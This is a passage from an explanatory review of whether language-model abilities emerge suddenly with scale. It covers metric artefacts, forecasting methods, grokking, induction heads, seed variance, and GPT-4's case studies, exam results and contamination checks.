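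Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold was still there. They also identified a problem with the Brier score. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and lower is better. Above the threshold, the models' Brier scores did improve smoothly, but only towards 0.75. The models were becoming less confident in their guesses and not more accurate. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a real threshold, just as an exact-match curve can invent one.

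This is good evidence that some thresholds are not caused by the scoring method, but it has limits that matter for reasoning. Du and colleagues report continuous metrics only for MMLU and C-Eval, which depend heavily on knowledge. They scored GSM8K, the multi-step reasoning test, only by exact match, so the p^L explanation remains possible there. Snell and colleagues also found thresholds that remained under a continuous metric, but on MMLU and a test of common sense. The figure of 2.2 applies only to one set of training data and one tokenizer.

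The curves that Du and colleagues found bend at the threshold and then climb gradually, so they look more like a continuous phase transition than a first-order one. The four thresholds coincide, which might mean that the tests share some underlying skill. However, two of the tests closely resemble the other two, and the researchers did not look for such a skill inside the networks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

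### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

The forecast that OpenAI made for HumanEval, the programming test, fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account well. OpenAI did not extrapolate the pass rate itself. It used the logarithm, averaged over problems, which roughly followed

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. Taking the logarithm undoes the distortion of exact match. If a model gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L, then −log(p^L) is L times −log p, or L times the loss per token, and loss falls smoothly. The match is only approximate for programs, because many different programs can solve the same problem.

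OpenAI sorted the problems covered by its forecast into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the other forecasts were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. On ordinary programming problems, GPT-4 was about as capable as expected from the much smaller models. But the forecast did not cover the problems that smaller models never solved, which is where a new kind of reasoning would show up.

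OpenAI also described one task, Hindsight Neglect, that went against the trend. It tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth making given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the decline, although extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a further drop. This is a single task, but it is the clearest break with smaller models in that part of the technical report. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

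### Why benchmark scores resist prediction

Unpredictability is half of what Wei and colleagues meant by emergence, so better forecasts would weaken the claim even if some curves do bend. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps of scoring to find where predictability disappears.

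The calculation of a multiple-choice score begins with the probability of the right answer among everything the model could write. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. Comparing the right answer with the other options reduced that share to about 40%, and turning the result into right or wrong reduced it again.

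Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from model size because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. Larger models tend to raise the probabilities of both the right answer and the wrong options, by amounts that vary widely, and these variations do not cancel out over many questions. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 paper, in which switching to a continuous metric seemed to make progress predictable.

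### Attempts to forecast a threshold

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a threshold from models that had not reached it. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than models that only see examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the starting point further. They described each curve as

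score = A·max(E − loss, 0) + B

where B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is the rate of improvement after that. Then they measured how E changes with the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolated to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers fitted this to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, all of which scored at or near chance, and checked the results against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts worked using models trained with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only about 2 times less on the other two tests. For APPS, a harder programming test, they predicted that the LLaMA 2 series would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the largest LLaMA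 2 model has 70 billion.

A factor of four is much smaller than the factor of a thousand in OpenAI's forecast, but OpenAI was predicting performance on problems that small models could already sometimes solve. The fine-tuning result also makes it harder to say that an ability is absent, because a model may fail a task when prompted but manage it after training on a few hundred more examples. Snell and colleagues did not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability already there or speeds up a real change inside the network.

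In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made a test gradually easier until small models could score on it, for example by putting a worked solution in the prompt with some of its words hidden. On GSM8K without hints, the Delphi models scored near zero until training compute reached about 10^22 operations. With half of the solution's words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model, and more help had much the same effect as more compute.

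The researchers could therefore fit one formula to both quantities and use it to predict the score without help. In one version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Using only Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 operations, this version predicted the 25.9% score of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 percentage points. A standard forecast from the same models was off by 13 points. Across several model families and three tests, including competition mathematics, using hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

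These results are strong evidence that later success can be predicted even while small models score zero, because something relevant to the test was already improving in them. That might not be reasoning, though, since using half a solution is a different skill from finding one. The larger models also existed already, so these were forecasts of known results. And the main comparisons leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, which would have been the best test of whether the method falsely predicts success.

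*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) also uses worked solutions, but the model does not have to write anything. The researchers feed it an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token, giving more weight to informative places such as rare words. A combination of these measures ranked 18 reasoning models on tests that the researchers had held back, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. In forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute, the new measures had about half the error of existing methods.

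Loss appears to predict scores well within one series of models but poorly between series. Du and colleagues, who found that loss predicts scores well, kept the data, the tokens and the basic design the same. Patel and colleagues, who found ordinary loss a weak predictor, compared models from six families with different training. They also cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolated reliably. Forecasting has improved, but no one has a method that works for every ability, however far the forecast extrapolates.

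### The limits of one run per size

Each point on most of the curves in this debate comes from a single training run. Training depends on chance, through the starting parameters and the order of the data, so with one run per size nobody can tell whether a model succeeded because it was larger or because that run happened to go well. The tests also add noise. One BIG-bench task on logical arguments that Wei and colleagues studied has 32 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points.

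Developers also change the data and design from one model family to the next, so differences in scores may not be due to size alone. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used a similar amount of compute, so the two series line up differently depending on whether the horizontal axis shows parameters or compute. Scores also depend on the prompt, and Zhao recommends comparing them with examples in the prompt, with instructions only, and with neither.

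Repeating the training helps only if researchers look at the runs separately. The Delphi series has three runs at every level of compute except the highest, more than most series have, but van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the three before fitting their curves. If one run had learned a skill completely and the other two not at all, the average would look the same as if all three had learned a third of it. Averaging can hide abrupt changes in individual models, as it can with the children in the conservation experiments.

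## Experiments that watch models during training

Psychologists had to test the same child repeatedly to find out whether the child's thinking changed suddenly. Researchers can test a language model repeatedly by saving copies of it, called checkpoints, as it trains. Training adjusts the model's parameters in rounds called steps. The public Pythia models each come with 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

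A plot of finished models compares different networks, often only a handful. Checkpoints come from one network learning from one stream of data, so little varies except the amount of training. If a skill appears between two checkpoints, researchers can compare the network just before and just after, look for the parts that changed, and repeat the run with those parts altered. They cannot do this with the gap between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 280-billion-parameter one. But the control parameter in these experiments is training time, so a jump during training does not show that a larger model differs in kind from a smaller one.

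### Grokking

The best-understood sudden change involves modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of such operations, including division on a "clock" with 97 numbers. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations. The researchers trained it on half of the equations and tested it on the rest.

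The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed hardly any ability on equations it hadn't trained on until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of those right. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking". The network had memorised the examples long before it had a rule that worked on new ones. On these figures, the improvement took up most of the run, though it looks more sudden on their graph because the time axis is logarithmic.

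The delay also depended on the amount of training data. On a different operation, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the scores on training equations and new equations rose closer together in time.

### The gradual change behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It learned to turn each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and going past 113 amounts to going once round the circle. The network scores each possible answer c by roughly

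score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with a somewhat different weight for each k. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 on this clock. When c is 37, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5 if the weights are equal. For the neighbouring answer, 38, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2.

The researchers confirmed this by editing the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing all the others reduced the loss by 70%. They could then look for the circuit at earlier checkpoints using "progress measures", which track the mechanism instead of the test score. One was the loss when they kept only the five frequencies, and another was the loss on the training sums when they removed those five.

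| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Inside the network | Results on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circuit forms and gradually takes over from memory | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds the memorised answers | Sudden improvement |

The circuit was therefore in place well before the jump. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, which shrinks the parameters throughout training and so favours whichever of two solutions works with smaller parameters. The loss on new sums, a continuous measure, also fell suddenly, so exact-match scoring cannot explain the jump.

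They needed the finished circuit to define their progress measures, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Weight decay is probably not the whole explanation. Their networks did not grok without it or some similar constraint, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run.

Grokking also depends heavily on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images and language, and eliminated it on the kind of arithmetic where it first appeared. Language models train on a huge variety of text instead of repeating the same few thousand examples. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the internal representation of numbers grows smoothly when a model trains on language. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody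 has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale training.

### Induction heads

Models trained on ordinary text go through at least one sudden change. It involves in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text without changing the parameters. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this change in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

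Suppose a model reads A B C A B and has to predict the next token. C is the obvious guess because it followed B the first time. A transformer can make this prediction with two attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens each token takes information from. One head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so C is marked as coming after B. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the current B, finds the token with that record, and makes C more likely. The letters can stand for any tokens, so the heads apply a general rule rather than recall a stored phrase. For example, this rule helps a model complete "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter* once the name has appeared.

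Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. At that level, the models typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one, up from less than 1.2 times. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump. No change to the training settings was scheduled then.

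To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers altered the architecture. An attention head finds tokens by their "keys", and normally a key describes only the token itself in the first layer. The researchers mixed in the key of the token before:

new key(j) = s·key(j) + (1 − s)·key(j − 1)

Here j is the token's position, and each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", a single layer is enough to form an induction head. One-layer models normally develop little in-context learning, but with this change they developed much more, and in deeper models the jump came earlier. Disabling the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning.

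This is strong evidence about small models. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each large model and did not disable any heads in those models, so they could show only that the two changes happened at about the same time. They acknowledge that both changes could result from something else, such as the network learning to combine its layers.

Later studies looked at what sets the timing. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that five sets of Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, all jumped at about 2.1 billion tokens. The models shared a batch size and text length, which suggests that these settings mattered more than the number of parameters. The heads that record the previous token developed one checkpoint earlier. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found in a simplified transformer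 that the wait grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length quadruples the wait.

The new ability can also fade. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the measure of induction fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. Gradual changes in individual parts can together produce a sharp overall change. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, but their combined effect was abrupt.

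### Dividing training into stages

Olsson and colleagues knew which kind of attention head to look for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tried to find stages of training without choosing a skill in advance. They used the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters.

Around a minimum of the loss, the parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second parameter has no effect, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. A low λ means that many changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged,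 so the network is in effect simpler than its number of parameters suggests.

The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With n data points, a Bayesian learner settles on the region of parameters with roughly the lowest value of

n·L + λ·log n

where L is the loss in that region. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but its λ is higher by 10. The learner stays with the simpler region until n reaches about 9,100 and then switches to the more accurate one. Language models do not learn by Bayesian updating, so for them this is only an analogy.

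Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient, λ, as they trained a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used the plateaus in its curve as boundaries to divide training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second it learned longer common phrases. The attention heads that record the previous token appeared in the third stage and the induction heads in the fourth. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

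The method found the known transition without using prior knowledge of where it was, which is evidence that the method works. But the researchers interpreted the stages after training was over. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

### A sudden gain in grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps in all three main runs.

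During the fall, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as "chased" and "ball" in "the dog chased a ball". Soon afterwards, but still during the fall, the model's scores began to rise on a grammar test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The abrupt changes remained when the researchers used continuous measures.

They then trained BERT with a penalty for attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the internal structure did not form and the model did not master the more complex grammar, which shows that the structure was necessary for learning it. Comparing finished models would not have revealed this, because the amount of structure in a model did not correlate with its abilities across random seeds.

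However, models rewarded for the structure throughout training improved faster at first but ended up worse. Penalizing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with other useful ways of predicting words.

Each break marks the point where the slope of the curve changed most. Even a very smooth curve has such a point, so locating it doesn't show that the change was sudden. The evidence for a sudden change is that the curve fell steeply, and did so at the same stage with each seed.

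### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

Other skills develop gradually, even in the same run. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses probes, simple classifiers that test whether a piece of information can be read from a network's internal activity. The accuracy of probes for the moral or emotional tone of a single word rose from chance to its plateau within 1,000 steps. Probes for syntax and for meanings that depend on several words improved slowly. The paper suggests that skills based on individual words appear suddenly and skills that combine words appear gradually, which would make reasoning a poor candidate for a sudden change. But this rule does not seem to hold in general, because induction heads and the grammar transition in BERT both involve relations between words, and both appeared abruptly.

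A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes, as the quantization model predicts. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these changes by tracking the loss on each predicted token separately and dividing each change in that loss among the directions in which the parameters had moved. If movement in one direction lowered the loss on a token by 0.3 and movement in another raised it by 0.2, an ordinary curve would show only a fall of 0.1. They then grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways at similar times.

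They first tried this on a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens and units but did not pick out the sums that required carrying. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% using the new method. About 36% of the new groups had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss curve had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary curves.

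The researchers repeated the analysis on a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions, and 22 of them had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups showed sudden changes while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

This is good evidence that a smooth average can hide abrupt learning, but it does not show that all learning is abrupt. In each direction, the method leaves out tokens whose loss rises, and in the addition experiment these were nearly half of all tokens. The researchers also chose the final descriptions of the English groups by hand. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, so nobody knows whether a large model would produce the same results.

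Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition in an even smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Averaged over five seeds, several statistics of its output changed direction at around epochs 230 to 250, although the loss stayed smooth. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

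Hong and Hong argue that scoring cannot explain the transition because their statistics are continuous. However, all of these statistics depend on sorting the output into correct and incorrect words, and a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. Gradual improvement on single letters can therefore produce a jump in correct words, as Schaeffer and colleagues described. The result is weak evidence of a phase change without a mechanism inside the network or an experiment that moves the transition.

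### Hundreds of runs from different seeds

Even a detailed record of one run cannot show how much of the result was luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and on counting, using 250. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

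At many sizes, some networks did well on the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success and the average score of the successful networks both rose mostly gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Researchers who train one model per size will usually see something close to the most common result, so they are likely to report a jump.

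Suppose 30% of networks succeed at one size and 70% at the next. Someone who trains a single network at each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like emergence. The chance of seeing the reverse is 9%. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues could choose one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

They checked whether the scoring rule produced the two clusters. The clusters remained when they replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously as the network's predictions change.

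There was also a real threshold at three layers. No network with fewer layers did well at the longer additions, and successful networks appeared abruptly at three. The researchers take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only at much larger sizes, so anyone reading the threshold from the jump on an ordinary graph would have placed it too high.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much. For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. The smaller model gave these results:

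| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored close to zero |
| 10% | One cluster close to zero, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All scored around 25% or above |

The larger model's runs did not split this way at 10%, since all of them scored around 25% or above. The smaller model's two clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test indicated that they were unlikely to be due to chance. The loss on ordinary text, however, formed a single cluster.

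However, guessing on MMLU earns 25%, so the models near zero were failing to give an answer in the required form. Many of the "successful" ones had learned little more than to pick one of the options. The experiment therefore shows a split in whether models learned the answer format, which is a much smaller finding than a split in reasoning. It also began with trained models and randomised only part of them, so it is weak evidence of how much complete training runs would differ.

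A third experiment tested a more abstract skill, turning statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?". The examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one based on word order, but only the first is correct for English. Networks with three layers scored about 70%, which means they followed neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

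In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested many checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. On a task that required repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. The ability appeared at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models.

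In the runs the researchers examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. At the same time, several attention heads shifted from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint from just before the jump, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, that checkpoint gained most of the improvement. This suggests that the network already had most of what it needed and lacked only the ability to find the right tokens.

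Each of these tasks consisted of a single example, and the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on that same example, so the size of the recovery may be overstated. Still, a test with artificial data supports their explanation. When they steered a network's attention towards the correct pattern from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

### Neither "emergence" nor "mirage"

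These results contradict the idea that an ability switches on at a particular model size. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ so much that one has a skill the other lacks entirely. Size affects the chance that a network acquires the skill, and usually how early it does so. To forecast an ability, researchers would need to estimate both the chance that a training run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. They can't get either estimate from a graph with one model per size.

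The results also contradict the idea that sudden gains are only a product of scoring. Several of the changes appear in the loss, and researchers have moved or prevented some by altering a specific part of the network. On the tasks Zhao and colleagues studied, successes and failures still formed separate groups under a continuous measure. These results refute a stronger claim than Schaeffer and colleagues made, since they allowed that some emergent abilities might be real.

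The evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Naomi Saphra co-wrote the papers on grammar, hidden breakthroughs and random seeds, as well as the survey by Barez and colleagues. Results from a separate group, Baherwani and colleagues, agree with the finding that success depends on the seed. The survey concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that researchers still cannot generally tell which jumps reflect a real change inside a model.

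### The distance from these experiments to GPT-4

None of these experiments involved GPT-4, and most used models thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. The sudden changes were in narrow skills such as repeating a sequence, carrying a digit or forming a question, and they came at different times, so they do not show a single threshold for reasoning.

Induction heads are the best candidate for a broader change, because many tasks depend on using earlier text. But they form in every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied, and the improvement is about equally large regardless of size. In large models, they form after only 1–2% of training. GPT-3 would have gone through the same transition, so induction heads cannot explain why people found GPT-4 so different.

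The seed experiments suggest another possibility. If larger models learn many skills more reliably, GPT-4 could have learned a number of skills that its predecessors lacked, each abruptly. Users would then notice a large difference even though the chance of learning each skill had risen smoothly with scale. Testing this would require checkpoints from GPT-4 and its predecessors, ideally from several training runs of each. The experiments also cover only learning from examples, whereas later reasoning models gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

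## Case studies and exams of GPT-4

Nearly all the direct evidence about GPT-4 comes from giving it tasks and marking the results. This work began with two documents in March 2023. Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" is a case study, and OpenAI's technical report compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people. Critics then asked how much of GPT-4's success came from reasoning and how much from having seen similar problems in training.

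### The Microsoft case study

Bubeck and his colleagues studied GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by psychologists, and they made up their own tasks instead of relying on benchmarks. In his interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck gave three reasons for avoiding benchmarks. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so any published test might be in it. GPT-4 also scored so well on existing benchmarks that the scores gave little information about its limits. Finally, a benchmark needs a right answer to compare with, which is a problem for tasks like writing a film review, where a good response may look nothing like the reference.

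He also worried that tests designed for people take some human abilities for granted. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the website that hosted it. But GPT-4 would not have remembered its work the next day, an ability interviewers don't test because they assume every candidate has it.

In the best-known task, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing pictures as code. The code produced an imperfect unicorn with a horn, a tail and the other expected parts. Bubeck was sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, and concluded that GPT-4 understood the concept. The drawing suggests that GPT-4 could combine facts about unicorns with a programming language. It is weaker evidence that the training data contained nothing similar, because Bubeck could not search that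 data, and TikZ code for a horse would have helped GPT-4 a lot.

GPT-4's tool use is harder to explain as memorization. Once told that it could use a search engine, GPT-4 ran searches when it lacked information. It could also use commands that the user had just invented and described in plain English, and those commands cannot have been in its training data.

Bubeck traced the failure on the altered sum to the way GPT-4 produces text one word at a time, without first trying out the options. Its wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, which led to further mistakes. GPT-4 could solve some Olympiad-level problems and still make mistakes when adding two numbers, often because it skipped a step. Making it write out every step helped, and reasoning models are now trained to do this. GPT-4 also invented facts, such as the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

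The main objection to the study is that outsiders could not repeat it. They had no access to the early version of GPT-4, and OpenAI published examples in which the early and public versions answered the same request differently. Anyone who failed to reproduce a result could not tell whether the researchers had been lucky or the model had changed. Improvised tasks also give no success rate unless the researchers count every attempt, including the dull ones. Bubeck was right that published tests become less reliable over time, but researchers can write new problems, set the scoring rules in advance and publish everything afterwards.

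### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same exams

OpenAI used past papers and commercial practice exams. The prompts for multiple-choice questions included worked examples, and hired graders marked the formal essays. These are some of the results, with approximate percentiles among human candidates:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for lawyers) | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
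| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |
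| LeetCode, hard programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 are large but very uneven. Its score rose 80 percentile points on the bar exam, did not change on two writing tests, and fell slightly on the AMC 10. A general improvement in reasoning should have shown up in mathematics and programming contests, where memorised facts help least, but GPT-4 remained weak in both.

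The programming results also conflict with Bubeck's description of GPT-4 as "absolutely superhuman at coding". GPT-4 solved no problems in about half of the simulated Codeforces contests. The interview questions were probably easier or more familiar to the model, though nobody outside OpenAI could check whether they were more familiar.

Training on human feedback barely changed GPT-4's exam results. On the multiple-choice sections, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before that training and 74.0% after. Its ability therefore came mainly from learning to predict text, as Bubeck supposed.

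### The disputed bar exam percentile

GPT-4's bar exam result made the most headlines. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had given no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile, and that the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The figure matches a chart from an Illinois bar exam held in February. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and the median score was lower in February, at about 264 compared with 282 in July.

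Martínez recalculated GPT-4's position against other groups. The July figures come from an Illinois chart. The other two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a normal distribution.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

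The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. No single row is correct, since each makes a different comparison. But a claim to have beaten 90% of candidates suggests a comparison with all candidates, and the February group is a poor sample of them.

The re-analysis lowers GPT-4's rank much more than it lowers the gain over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also drops, to about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the gain is still 60 percentile points.

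But percentiles, like exact-match scoring, can make steady progress look abrupt. Most candidates have middling scores, so a model overtakes many more people for each point it gains in the middle of the range than at the bottom. Martínez estimates that going from 210 to 240 points moves a candidate from the 1st to the 9th percentile of first-timers, while going from 270 to 300 moves a candidate from the 31st to the 64th.

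Martínez also checked the scores themselves and replicated the multiple-choice result. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly in the new trials, compared with 75.7% in the original ones. But the score depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples and detailed instructions. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on this half of the exam.

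The essay scores are less certain. The graders were lawyers, but they did not report using the official marking guidelines or having training in bar exam grading. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers from Maryland whose scores are unknown.

### Looking for test questions in the training data

Exam questions in the training data could have inflated any of these scores. To check, OpenAI searched the data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It found none of the bar exam questions, 39% of the LSAT questions and all of the GRE Writing tasks. It then rescored each exam without the questions it had found.

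With contaminated questions removed, scores rose about as often as they fell. GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169. Its score on the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature fell from 73% to 60%, but only ten questions were left. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall.

That is reasonable for exact copies, but a search for identical strings misses questions that someone has reworded or translated, and it cannot detect training on hundreds of questions of the same type. Martínez adds that a model trained on so much legal text is in effect taking a closed-book exam with access to the book.

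Other researchers tried to get round the problem by changing the surface details of the questions but not the method of solution, so that remembered answers would be no use. Wu and colleagues argued in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) that a model with a general method should do about as well on the altered task, while one that depends on familiar conditions should do worse. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, which did better than chance on most of the altered tasks. This indicates some general ability, but part of the models' skill depended on the usual conditions.

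A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "How are you?" becomes "Ubj ner lbh?". This shift is much more common on the internet than a shift of, say, 12, because people often use it to hide spoilers in online forums. The decoding procedure is the same for both. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses this case to explain why a system trained to predict internet text may do worse on one version of a task than another, even if the two are equally hard in principle.

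### Altered analogy problems

The longest debate over altered problems was about analogies, which psychologists use to measure how well people handle new problems. It began when *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

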